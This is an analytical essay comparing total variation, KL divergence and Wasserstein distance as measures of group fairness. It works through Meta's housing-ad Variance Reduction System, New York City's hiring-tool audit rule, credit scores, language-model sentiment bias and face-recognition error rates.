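Meta calculates this once for men and women, using the sex reported in their profiles, and once for four categories of race and ethnicity: White, Hispanic, African American and Other. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas. If the eligible ratios for men and women are 50 percent each and the delivery ratios are 40 and 60 percent, the variance is 0.10, which means a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to go to men instead of women for the ratios to match.

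The settlement calls this measure the earth mover's distance or Wasserstein metric, as does Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance. But the formula Guidehouse applies is total variation, the special case of Wasserstein distance in which every category is equally far from every other. The difference in name doesn't matter here, because races and sexes have no natural order that a different ground distance could reflect.

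*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta applies the system inside the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each ad competes with a score equal to the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will click or take another desired action, plus a quality score. Once an ad is running, Meta periodically measures its variance. A machine learning model then raises or lowers the bid for particular users, so that the ad wins more auctions for a group that has seen too little of it and fewer for a group that has seen too much. The model isn't given any individual's race or sex.

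### Thresholds and results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold of 5 or 10 percent. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For example, for ads with at least 300 impressions, the target for race at the 10 percent threshold rose from 69.7 percent in April to 80.1 percent in December.

The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024, which come from the report Guidehouse issued in October 2024 and updated that December.

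| Variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but about one in six housing ads with at least 300 impressions had a variance above 10 percent for race, and more than a third were above 5 percent.

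The thresholds are also looser than they may sound. Suppose men and women have equal eligible ratios and men receive 40 percent of an ad's impressions. The variance is 10 percent, which just meets the higher threshold, but men see the ad at two-thirds the rate women do, an impact ratio of 0.67. At a variance of 5 percent, the ratio is 0.82. The four-fifths rule was written for hiring and doesn't bind Meta, but only the 5 percent threshold would satisfy it in this example.

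Guidehouse recalculated the variances from impression counts Meta supplied and got exactly the coverage Meta had reported. It also tested Meta's methods on 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads. Some real impressions were missing from the calculation because Meta didn't know the user's sex or couldn't estimate their race. Guidehouse then counted every ad with inconsistent impression totals or too small a sample of eligible users as a failure. This lowered coverage for race at 10 percent from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, which was still above the target.

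This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence about the ads themselves. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could do little to check the impression counts.

### What happened in 2026

When the parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta kept the VRS after that date. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* dates from January 2025, before oversight ended.

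Meta's rules for advertisers seem to have changed little. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still required advertisers to declare housing ads and barred them from choosing an audience by gender or zip code. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, compared versions of a related Meta page from June 28 and August 1 and found that two of 39 sentences had been modified. These rules don't show what happened to the VRS, because it works inside the auction, where advertisers can't see it, and Meta could have switched it off without changing them.

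The settlement did not cover employment or credit ads, but Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) promised to extend the VRS to both. Neither covered education ads, but in July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., allowed a separate lawsuit over them to proceed under the city's human rights and consumer protection laws. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed that case, expects state law to matter more as the federal government retreats from civil rights enforcement.

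### What the settlement counts

Imana and colleagues criticise what the settlement counts and omits. Most of their objections would apply equally if the parties had chosen KL divergence.

First, counting impressions can hide a difference in how many people an ad reaches. Suppose an apartment ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. If the eligible ratios are equal, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people an ad reaches instead. The total variation distance in this example would then be 0.49, with equal shares as the reference.

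A platform can also reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people, which is called levelling down. Suppose an ad has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the eligible audience is half men and half women. The variance is 10 percent. Removing 200 of the men's impressions brings it to zero without showing the ad to any more women. Any distance between two sets of shares has this weakness because shares don't include the total, so an auditor would also need to report the number of people reached in each group.

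Coverage also counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as an ad with a million. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, as a stand-in for housing ads. A target of 81 percent lets a platform leave 19 percent of ads uncorrected. Those ads would account for 79 percent of all impressions if they were the largest ones, compared with about 19 percent if the platform picked them at random.

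There is no sign that Meta picked ads this way. Its coverage in 2024 was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, although that comparison can't rule out special treatment for the largest campaigns.

Because total variation is a share of impressions, multiplying an ad's variance by its impressions gives the number that went to the wrong group. An ad with 1,000 impressions and a variance of 20 percent misdirected 200 of them. An ad with a million impressions and a variance of 10 percent misdirected 100,000, yet only this second ad meets the 10 percent threshold. A regulator could add up these numbers over all ads and publish the total alongside the coverage. It would have to calculate the variance for each ad before adding, because if impressions were pooled, an ad skewed towards men would offset one skewed towards women.

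### Testing the system with real ads

To test the VRS from outside Meta, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which they inferred would turn the VRS on. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women.

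Without the VRS, the variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance for gender needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

These figures rely on an estimate of Meta's eligible ratios, which outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues used the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with the VRS as their estimate. This assumes that the system works, and it makes those ads look closer to the target. The experiment shows that the system delivered very different ads, from golf to hair products, to similar audiences, but not whether those audiences matched the true eligible ratios.

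The results for reach and cost don't depend on that estimate. With the VRS on, the ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, so the levelling down did occur in practice. The campaigns were small and lasted one day, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. The percentages may therefore not apply to a large landlord's advertising.

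Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single campaign with the VRS, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers can't choose an audience by gender for real housing ads, so Meta would have to divide the budget itself. But the result suggests that ad delivery can have a low total variation distance without reaching fewer people.

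Meta's voluntary extension of the system to employment and credit ads had much less effect. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without any declaration. The variance for those two categories stayed above 10 percent, the settlement's higher threshold for housing.

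*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's judgement of what is relevant to them. That could produce audiences with a high variance for a reason few people would object to, and the formula cannot be used to distinguish such a case from discrimination.

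### A group that never sees the ad

One objection does concern total variation itself. Suppose a housing ad targets an area where Black users have an eligible ratio of 4 percent, and none of them sees it. Their 4 percent of the impressions goes to everyone else:

Variance = ½ · ( |0.04 − 0| + |0.96 − 1| ) = 0.04

The ad passes the 5 percent threshold even though it excluded Black users completely. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, about 40 should have gone to Black users, so chance would not plausibly explain their exclusion.

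KL divergence from the eligible audience to the actual one is infinite, because it includes the term 0.04 · ln(0.04/0), so the ad would fail at any finite threshold. But with the actual audience first, the divergence is only 0.041 nats, and an auditor who chose that order could miss the exclusion too.

The same weakness affects groups that get some of the ad's impressions but far fewer than their share. A variance of 5 percent allows a group to lose up to five percentage points, which is a small part of a large group's share but all of a small group's. The table gives the largest cut each threshold permits, relative to the impressions the group would get if the delivery ratio equalled the eligible ratio.

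| Group's eligible ratio | Largest cut at 5% variance | Largest cut at 10% variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |

A defender of total variation can reply that the figure of 0.04 is correct, because four percent of the impressions went to the wrong people, and that the mistake was to apply one threshold to groups of very different sizes. The regulator could set a threshold for each group, for example by requiring every delivery ratio to be at least 80 percent of the eligible ratio. Black users in this example would then have to receive at least 3.2 percent of the impressions, and the ad would fail.

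This reply works, but the added rule is a ratio test, much like the four-fifths rule, so total variation no longer protects small groups on its own. The added rule also needs enough data. If an ad has 300 impressions, a group with a 4 percent share should receive about 12, but chance alone would put the group below the 80 percent limit nearly a quarter of the time. And the rule protects only the groups on the list. The settlement puts everyone who is not White, Hispanic or African American into a single category, so an ad that no Native American user saw could still have a variance of zero.

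## The case for Wasserstein distance

Many AI systems output scores, prices, salaries or ratings, where the size of a difference usually matters. Wasserstein distance takes that size into account, unlike KL divergence and total variation.

Suppose a system that suggests starting salaries always offers one group $100,000. If it always offers the other group $100,001, the difference is trivial, but if it always offers them $60,000, they have a serious complaint. Total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite in both cases, because the two groups never receive the same salary. The Wasserstein distance W1 is $1 in the first case and $40,000 in the second.

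In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) use a similar pair of incomes to argue that a measure of inequality should approach zero as the incomes approach each other. W1 does this, but total variation stays at 1 until the incomes are exactly equal, and then drops to 0.

Real scores often behave like these salaries. A model that calculates scores to six decimal places may give no two applicants the same score, and the total variation between the groups' observed scores is then 1 however the model treats the groups. An auditor has to group the scores into bands or smooth them first, and the result depends on how this is done. W1 can be calculated from the raw scores. Zhao (2021) points out in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* that W1 is generally finite for such samples, whereas KL divergence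 is not.

The same problem can arise when the groups share every outcome. Suppose an AI tool rates employees from 1 to 5 and gives each rating to 20 percent of men. Among women, only 10 percent get a 5, and the other 10 percent who would have got one at the men's rate get a 4 instead. Now suppose they get a 1. With men first, KL divergence is the same both times, since one rating has lost half its share and another has gained half as much again:

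0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.058

Total variation doesn't change either, but W1 is four times as large when the women drop to a 1.

| Difference between the groups | KL divergence | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 against $100,001 | infinite | 1 | $1 |
| $100,000 against $60,000 | infinite | 1 | $40,000 |
| 10 percent get a 4 instead of a 5 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 0.1 points |
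| 10 percent get a 1 instead of a 5 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 0.4 points |

For this reason, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses W1 to compare language models' answers with human survey answers on a scale from 1 to 10. It rejects KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence because they treat all mismatches between categories equally. It divides W1 by 9, the largest possible distance on that scale, so the result lies between 0 and 1. On the five-point scale, an auditor would divide by 4, which gives 0.025 and 0.1 for the two rating examples.

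### The area between two curves

For scores on a line, nobody has to search for the cheapest transport plan. Let F_A(t) be the share of group A that scores t or less, and F_B(t) the same share for group B. Plotted against t, each is a cumulative curve that climbs from 0 to 1. W1 is the area between the two curves:

W1(A, B) = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B score at or below some point t, any plan that turns A's distribution into B's must move at least 0.2 of the probability upward past t. Moving probability from 40 to 60 takes it past every point in between, so a plan's total movement, measured as probability times distance, equals the amount that passes each point, added up over all points. That total therefore can't be less than the area between the two cumulative curves.

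Matching the lowest scores in A with the lowest in B, and continuing upward, achieves this minimum. Because this plan keeps everyone in order, it never moves probability past the same point in both directions. If it did, someone who started lower would end up higher than someone who started above them. The plan therefore moves only the probability that has to cross each point.

The order-keeping plan matches the median member of group A with the median member of group B, the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and so on. W1 is the average gap between the outputs of matched people. If W1 between men's and women's premiums is $50, a woman's premium differs by an average of $50 from that of the man at the same percentile among men.

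If scores run from 0 to 1, W1 equals the gap between two groups' selection rates, averaged over all thresholds, as *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) showed. When an employer selects everyone who scores above t, group A's selection rate is 1 − F_A(t) and group B's is 1 − F_B(t), so the gap is the height between the curves at t. W1 is the area between the curves, which equals the average height on this scale. On a longer scale, the auditor divides W1 by the scale's length to get the average gap.

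In the earlier example, one group's scores were 40 or 60 and the other's were 20 or 80. Their selection rates differ by 50 percentage points at thresholds from 20 to 40 and from 60 to 80, and are equal at all other thresholds. The average difference over the 100-point scale is 20 percentage points, which matches the W1 of 20 points.

The groups in this example share no score, so total variation is 1, even though no threshold produces a gap above 50 percentage points. The gap at any threshold is at most the total variation, and W1 divided by the length of the scale is the average of these gaps, so it can never exceed total variation either.

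The averaging is useful when the people who build a score don't know how others will use it. Miroshnikov and his colleagues worked at Discover, an American lender, where developers generally choose a model before anyone sets the threshold. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann of SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, make the same case in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2024). SCHUFA sells scores to companies that make their own decisions. Averaging has no such advantage for yes/no outputs. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that the Wasserstein measure is then equivalent to the ordinary gap in selection rates.

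W1 doesn't show which group is worse off, but it splits easily into a part for thresholds that favour one group and a part for thresholds that favour the other. In the example with four scores, each part is half of the total. Becker and colleagues applied the split to a model they trained on data from 1,000 German borrowers. Among borrowers with good credit, the average gap between women's and men's selection rates was 0.083, of which 99 percent went against women. After they removed sex from the model's inputs, the gap was 0.048, of which 93 percent favoured women. The remaining gap was small enough to be chance, but the total alone would not have shown the change of direction.

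### New York's test at the median

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools, and for tools that give scores, the audits test only one threshold. The city's first draft of the rules compared the groups' average scores. The final rule, which DCWP put into effect on July 5, 2023, instead uses a scoring rate, defined as the rate at which people in a category "receive a score above the sample's median score" (quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). Auditors then calculate the impact ratio from these rates. They may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data (Inside Privacy, *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*).

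At the median, about half of all applicants pass. An employer who interviews only the top tenth learns little from the result.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) simulates cases in which both the draft and the final test fail to detect a difference between groups. In one, two groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The groups have the same average and median, so both tests give a perfect ratio of 1 however much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 2 and 18, W1 is 12.8 points. At a pass mark of 60, about 29 percent of the more varied group would pass, and almost nobody in the other group would.

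Another simulation puts the whole difference in the top half. Half of each group scores around 30, while the rest score around 70 in one group and around 80 in the other. About half of each group is above the median, so the groups look almost identical under the final rule. The ratio of the averages is 50 to 55, or 0.91, well above four-fifths. W1 is 5 points. If the scores in the top half are tightly clustered, a pass mark of 75 admits nearly half of one group and nobody from the other.

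Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives related to W1. They calculate the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, from selecting everyone to selecting nobody. One measure is the average of these ratios, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Unlike W1, both measures use ratios, to match American practice, and space the cut-offs by applicants' rank rather than score.

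Filippi and colleagues also tested real data from a recruitment company that had ten models score 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100. The company selected candidates with a cut-off of 50, so the outcome of its actual decision rule was known. Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the ratio, and they applied the usual 0.8. They checked each model for gender and ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four, the test at the median and the test at the company's cut-off disagreed about at least one group.

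| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off | Average ratio over all cut-offs | Cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 50% |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 50% |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 65% |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 66% |

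In three of the four rows, the group passed at the median but failed at the cut-off in use. That supports the complaint about the law, though less strongly than the count suggests. For models 1 and 2, the ratio at the median is so close to 0.8 that a few candidates could have changed the result. The clear failures were for candidates of two or more ethnicities in models 3 and 5. The median test still flagged model 3, because the ratio for Black candidates was 0.719. Only model 5 passed the median test for every group while clearly failing at the company's cut-off.

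The data don't clearly favor averaging over thresholds either. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average ratio is also above 0.8 in models 3 and 5, so it missed the same two problems as the median test. The share of acceptable cut-offs is below 80 percent in all four rows, so that measure caught both problems, but it also flagged model 2, which was fine at the cut-off the company used. Any average can dilute a disparity confined to a narrow range of scores, and so can W1, especially when the disparity is in rare extremes.

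Filippi and colleagues say that when someone knows the threshold, the auditor should just test the decisions made at it. That seems right, and it would have settled all four cases. When the threshold is only partly known, an auditor can give more weight to the plausible ones. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) generalizes the average to include such weights. A lender that has never approved applicants with scores below 0.6 could give thresholds below 0.6 no weight. An auditor could also report the largest gap at any threshold, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which smaller gaps at other thresholds can't dilute.

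### Whether stretching the scores should matter

Suppose a lender replaces every credit score with its square. If all the scores are positive, the ranking stays the same. KL divergence and total variation also stay the same, because each new score has the same probability in each group as the score it replaced. The same is true for any strictly increasing function. W1 usually changes, because it depends on the distances between scores, which have changed.

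Researchers disagree about whether this is a strength. Miroshnikov and colleagues require that the measured bias change under any transformation other than adding the same amount to every score. This requirement is hard to dispute when the scores are amounts of money. If a company doubles all its salaries, a $5,000 gap between the groups becomes $10,000.

Becker and colleagues object that many scores have no natural unit. A logistic regression, for example, can output an applicant's chance of repaying as a probability or as log-odds. Both versions rank the applicants identically and will most likely lead to the same decisions, but W1 between demographic groups depends on which version is used.

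They also warn that a dishonest lender could lower W1 by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are similar and compressing the parts where they differ. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5 and group B's evenly from 0.5 to 0.7, so W1 is 0.2. The lender then squeezes the range from 0.3 to 0.7 into the range from 0.48 to 0.52, and stretches the unused ranges on either side to fill the rest. W1 falls to 0.02, but everyone in B still ranks above everyone in A, and a lender who approves the top half of applicants still approves only B.

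Their solution is to replace each score with its rank in the whole population, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and calculate W1 on the ranks. This gives the average gap in selection rates across thresholds spaced evenly by number of applicants instead of by score points. If the groups in the example are equal in size, A occupies the lower half of the ranks and B the upper half, so W1 on the ranks is 0.5 both before and after the squeeze, the maximum for groups of equal size.

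The choice of statistic can change which problem looks worst. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They compared women with men who had the same actual outcome.

| Average gap in selection rates, to women's disadvantage | Thresholds spaced by score | Thresholds spaced by rank |
|---|---|---|
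| Among people who earned more than $50,000 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Among people who did not | 0.118 | 0.164 |

The gap among high earners looks larger when thresholds are spaced by score than when they are spaced by rank. The reverse is true for everyone else, because most people in the data have low scores and the ranked version puts most of its thresholds there. But Becker and colleagues found little difference between the two versions for COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

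Standardising by ranks discards the size of the gap between outputs, which is the information that made W1 attractive. In the salary example, if each of two equally sized groups always receives the same offer, the standardised distance is 0.5 whether the two offers are $100,000 and $100,001 or $100,000 and $60,000.

The dispute is largely about how the scores are used. If the number directly affects people, as with a salary, an insurance premium or a prison term, the auditor should use W1 in the original units. If the scores are only used to rank people, the ranked version is safer. Franks and Miroshnikov take roughly this position, writing that the ranked version may be preferable for measuring bias in the order that the scores produce. Miroshnikov had earlier, however, made sensitivity to scale a requirement.

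### Two area measures tested on the same models

In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) set out to replace the two measures reported in most research on demographic parity: the gap in average scores and the gap in selection rates at one threshold. Both gaps can be zero while the groups' distributions differ, as in the example with four scores.

Han and colleagues propose two areas. The first, between the cumulative curves, is W1. The second is between the density curves, which show how common each score is. They call this second area total variation, but their formula omits the usual factor of one half, so it runs from 0 to 2. Their total variation figures are halved below to match the definition used so far.

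Han and colleagues also set two requirements for a measure. It should be zero exactly when demographic parity holds, and it should not change when the scores are rescaled. Total variation meets both, but W1 meets only the first. Han and colleagues still recommend W1 because it can be estimated directly from the observed scores, whereas the density curves need smoothing. Miroshnikov and colleagues, by contrast, insist that a measure should change when the scores are rescaled.

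Han and colleagues then tested three ways of training a neural network on census data. The ordinary network had no fairness requirement. The second was penalized during training for any gap between the groups' average scores. The third was trained against an adversary, another network trained to predict each person's group from the score. These are the results for ACS-Employment, a dataset of 3.2 million people. The networks predicted who had a job, and the groups were men and women.

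| Training | Gap in average scores | W1 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.211 |
| Penalty on the gap in averages | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| Adversary | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The penalty produced the fairest model by average scores, removing 94 percent of the gap it was trained to remove. But W1 fell by only about half, so the score distributions for men and women still differed in shape even though their averages were nearly equal. The adversary's model was the best by a wide margin on both W1 and total variation. It also had the lowest W1 on every dataset, whereas the penalised model had the lower total variation twice, though by less than the adversary's results varied between runs.

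The results for race on the Adult data bear on the dispute over rescaling. The penalty cut W1 from 0.200 to 0.108 but barely moved total variation, from 0.323 to 0.311, as one would expect if training had pulled the groups' scores closer together without making them overlap much more. The penalty has helped if the lender charges interest in proportion to the score, but it may have changed very little if the lender approves a fixed share of applicants in order of score. An auditor who reports both measures can at least see the need to ask how the scores will be used.

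Reducing the distance can also greatly reduce accuracy. On the Adult data, with gender as the attribute, the adversary lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 76.3 percent. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset earned $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be nearly as accurate, and its distance would be zero on every measure.

### Choosing the ground distance

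For salaries and prices, the ground distance is obvious. For ordered categories, it is already a judgement. Return to the college that rejects, waitlists or accepts its applicants, and give rejection a value of 0 and acceptance a value of 1. Let w be the value of a place on the waitlist. The groups' cumulative shares differ by 0.2 after rejection and by 0.5 after the waitlist, so:

W1 = 0.2 · w + 0.5 · (1 − w)

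If a waitlist place is worth half an acceptance (w = 0.5), W1 is 0.35. If hardly anyone gets in from the waitlist and w is 0.1, W1 is 0.47. If nearly everyone does and w is 0.9, W1 is 0.23. So the auditor's assumption about the waitlist can double W1 without any change in the college's decisions.

The choice of w can reverse a ranking. Suppose the cumulative shares at another college differ by 0.4 after rejection and by 0.2 after the waitlist. With w at 0.1, this college has a W1 of 0.22 and looks much fairer than the first. With w at 0.9, it has a W1 of 0.38 and looks worse. An auditor could estimate w from admissions data or report the result for several values. Either is better than numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 without comment, which assumes that w is one half.

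For satisfaction ratings and survey answers, nobody knows whether the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree", but auditors usually assume it is. For unordered categories such as race or religion, the only defensible choice is usually to put every pair at the same distance, which reduces W1 to total variation.

Auditors also have to choose how much weight to give longer distances. W1 averages the distances, while W2 averages their squares and then takes the square root. In the rating example, when women get a 4 instead of a 5, W1 is 0.1 and W2 is 0.32. When they get a 1 instead of a 5, W1 is 0.4 and W2 is 0.63. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses W2 to compare how language models respond to different personas, with answers scored on a five-level rubric. It also reports that a common shortcut, which treats the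 scores as normally distributed, underestimated the exact distance by about 47 percent. Two audits that both report "Wasserstein distance" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

Free text is the hardest case for the Wasserstein distance, because someone has to decide how similar two replies are. Most auditors would first convert each reply into a number. KL divergence can compare two groups' replies one token at a time, without any judgment of similarity.

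Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) early on to compare how positive a model's texts were, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we..." and did the same for an accountant. The continuations about the baker were more positive, with a W1 of 0.13, which means that the share of texts counted as positive differed by 13 percentage points on average across all possible cut-offs. They chose W1 because users might set the cut-off themselves, or it might not be known when a model is trained.

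Their main experiments used language models they had trained on news and Wikipedia articles. They varied the country, occupation or first name in the prompts, using 10 countries, 29 occupations, and 17 female and 17 male names, so they could apply the same method to demographic groups and jobs.

The result depends on the classifier that scores the text, which can itself be biased. If it rates any sentence containing the word "Libya" as more negative, W1 will show a bias that the language model may not have. Huang and colleagues therefore used three classifiers. One of them only counted positive and negative words, which made it less accurate but also less likely to have picked up associations with particular groups. On 100 sentences, the classifiers' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 to 0.79, which is high enough to support a finding of a large difference but not to be sure of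 a small one.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to reduce the distance. People rated 50 continuations each of "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you", and W1 between the two sets of ratings fell from 0.333 before the training to 0.056 after it. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", it fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

The models achieved this partly by ignoring the prompt. In the version trained on news, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9 percent to as little as 1.8 percent under the strictest training. A model that wrote the same things about everybody would have a W1 of zero. So would a model that praised women for their looks and men for their intelligence in equally positive terms, because this ground distance measured only differences in sentiment.

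## Rare outcomes and conflicting rankings

Suppose a bank's AI system flags 1 percent of the customers in one group for suspected fraud, and 0.1 percent in another. It also offers an overdraft to 55 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. An auditor with time to investigate only one of these differences might choose the larger, but which one is larger depends on the measure.

| | Fraud flag | Overdraft |
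|---|---|---|
| Rates in the two groups | 1% and 0.1% | 55% and 50% |
| Ratio of the rates | 10 | 1.1 |
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| KL divergence, higher rate first | 0.0141 | 0.0050 |
| KL divergence, lower rate first | 0.0067 | 0.0050 |

The fraud flag's KL divergence is nearly three times the overdraft's, but its total variation distance is less than a fifth of the overdraft's. Changing the order of the groups halves the flag's KL divergence, but it remains higher than the overdraft's.

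If each group has 10,000 customers, the bank flags 90 more people for fraud in one group than in the other, and offers 500 more overdrafts. Total variation is based on these differences, however common or rare the outcome is. KL divergence measures how much evidence a decision gives, on average, about which group the customer belongs to. If all the decisions are about customers in the group with the higher rate, an observer needs about 490 decisions on fraud flags for the average evidence to favor that group by 1,000 to 1, and about 1,380 decisions on overdrafts.

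When two distributions are close, KL divergence is approximately:

KL(P||Q) ≈ ½ · Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

Dividing by Q(x) gives rare outcomes extra weight. A gap of 0.9 percentage points between rates of 50.9 and 50 percent produces a KL divergence of only 0.00016 nats, while the same gap between rates of 1 and 0.1 percent produces almost 90 times as much. The approximation is poor for a tenfold ratio, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives an exact inequality that supports the same conclusion. If an outcome has probability p in one group and a higher probability q in the other, the KL divergence with p first is at least (p − q)² / 2q. For a given gap, this minimum rises as the outcome gets rarer.

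Most people would probably worry more about the fraud flag, since a frozen account does more harm than a missing overdraft. KL divergence also gives the flag more weight, but because it is rare, not because it is harmful. An auditor who wants to include harm has to add it separately, for example by multiplying the number of extra people affected by an estimate of each person's loss.

### Between the gap and the ratio

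At a fixed ratio between the groups' rates, KL divergence also shrinks as the outcome gets rarer. A tenfold difference therefore ranks above the overdraft case only if the higher rate is above about 0.36 percent.

Auditors of face recognition often have to choose between gaps and ratios because some of the errors they study are very rare. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) examined a fairness score that adds up the groups' gaps in the rates of false matches, where the system takes two different people for the same person, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two pictures of one person. The gaps in false matches were so small that they typically made up more than half of the combined gap only with a weight of at least 0.99 out of 1.

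Ratios have the opposite problem. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that the ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate becomes unstable when the lowest is close to zero. If the group with the lowest rate has one false match in 10,000 attempts, a second false match would halve the ratio.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose a third option, which is to measure bias by how many people an auditor would have to test to detect the difference between the groups. A smaller number means a larger bias. They applied this measure to published results for five face recognition algorithms. The table shows how often each algorithm failed to make a correct match for White women and White men. The last column gives the KL divergence for the same rates, with women as the first argument.

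| Algorithm | Errors, women | Errors, men | Gap in points | Ratio | Sample needed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 13.8% | 9.6 | 1.69 | 279 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 10.6% | 3.4% | 7.1 | 3.07 | 205 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 9.9% | 2.9% | 7.0 | 3.42 | 193 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 1.74 | 946 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.0 | 3.46 | 462 | 0.023 |

Algorithm 1 is the most biased and algorithm 5 the least when they are ranked by the gap, which equals total variation here. Ranking by the ratio swaps these two. Ranking by the sample size makes algorithm 3 the most biased and algorithm 4 the least, with algorithms 1 and 5 in between.

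KL divergence gives exactly the same order as the sample size, as one would expect, since both depend on how quickly evidence of a difference builds up. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also show that as errors become rarer, their measure of bias rises if the gap between error rates is fixed and falls if the ratio is fixed. With a gap of 10 points, an auditor needs a sample of 319 to tell error rates of 20 and 30 percent apart, but only 42 for 0 and 10 percent. With a ratio of 2, the auditor needs 88 for rates of 20 and 40 percent and 463 for 5 and 10 percent.

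I think this is the best argument for using KL divergence on rare outcomes. KL divergence gives a rare error more weight than total variation does, though for a given ratio between the groups' error rates, its value still falls as the error gets rarer. But this weight comes from statistics, so there is no reason to expect it to match the weight a court or the people affected would choose.

### Small changes for many people, large changes for a few

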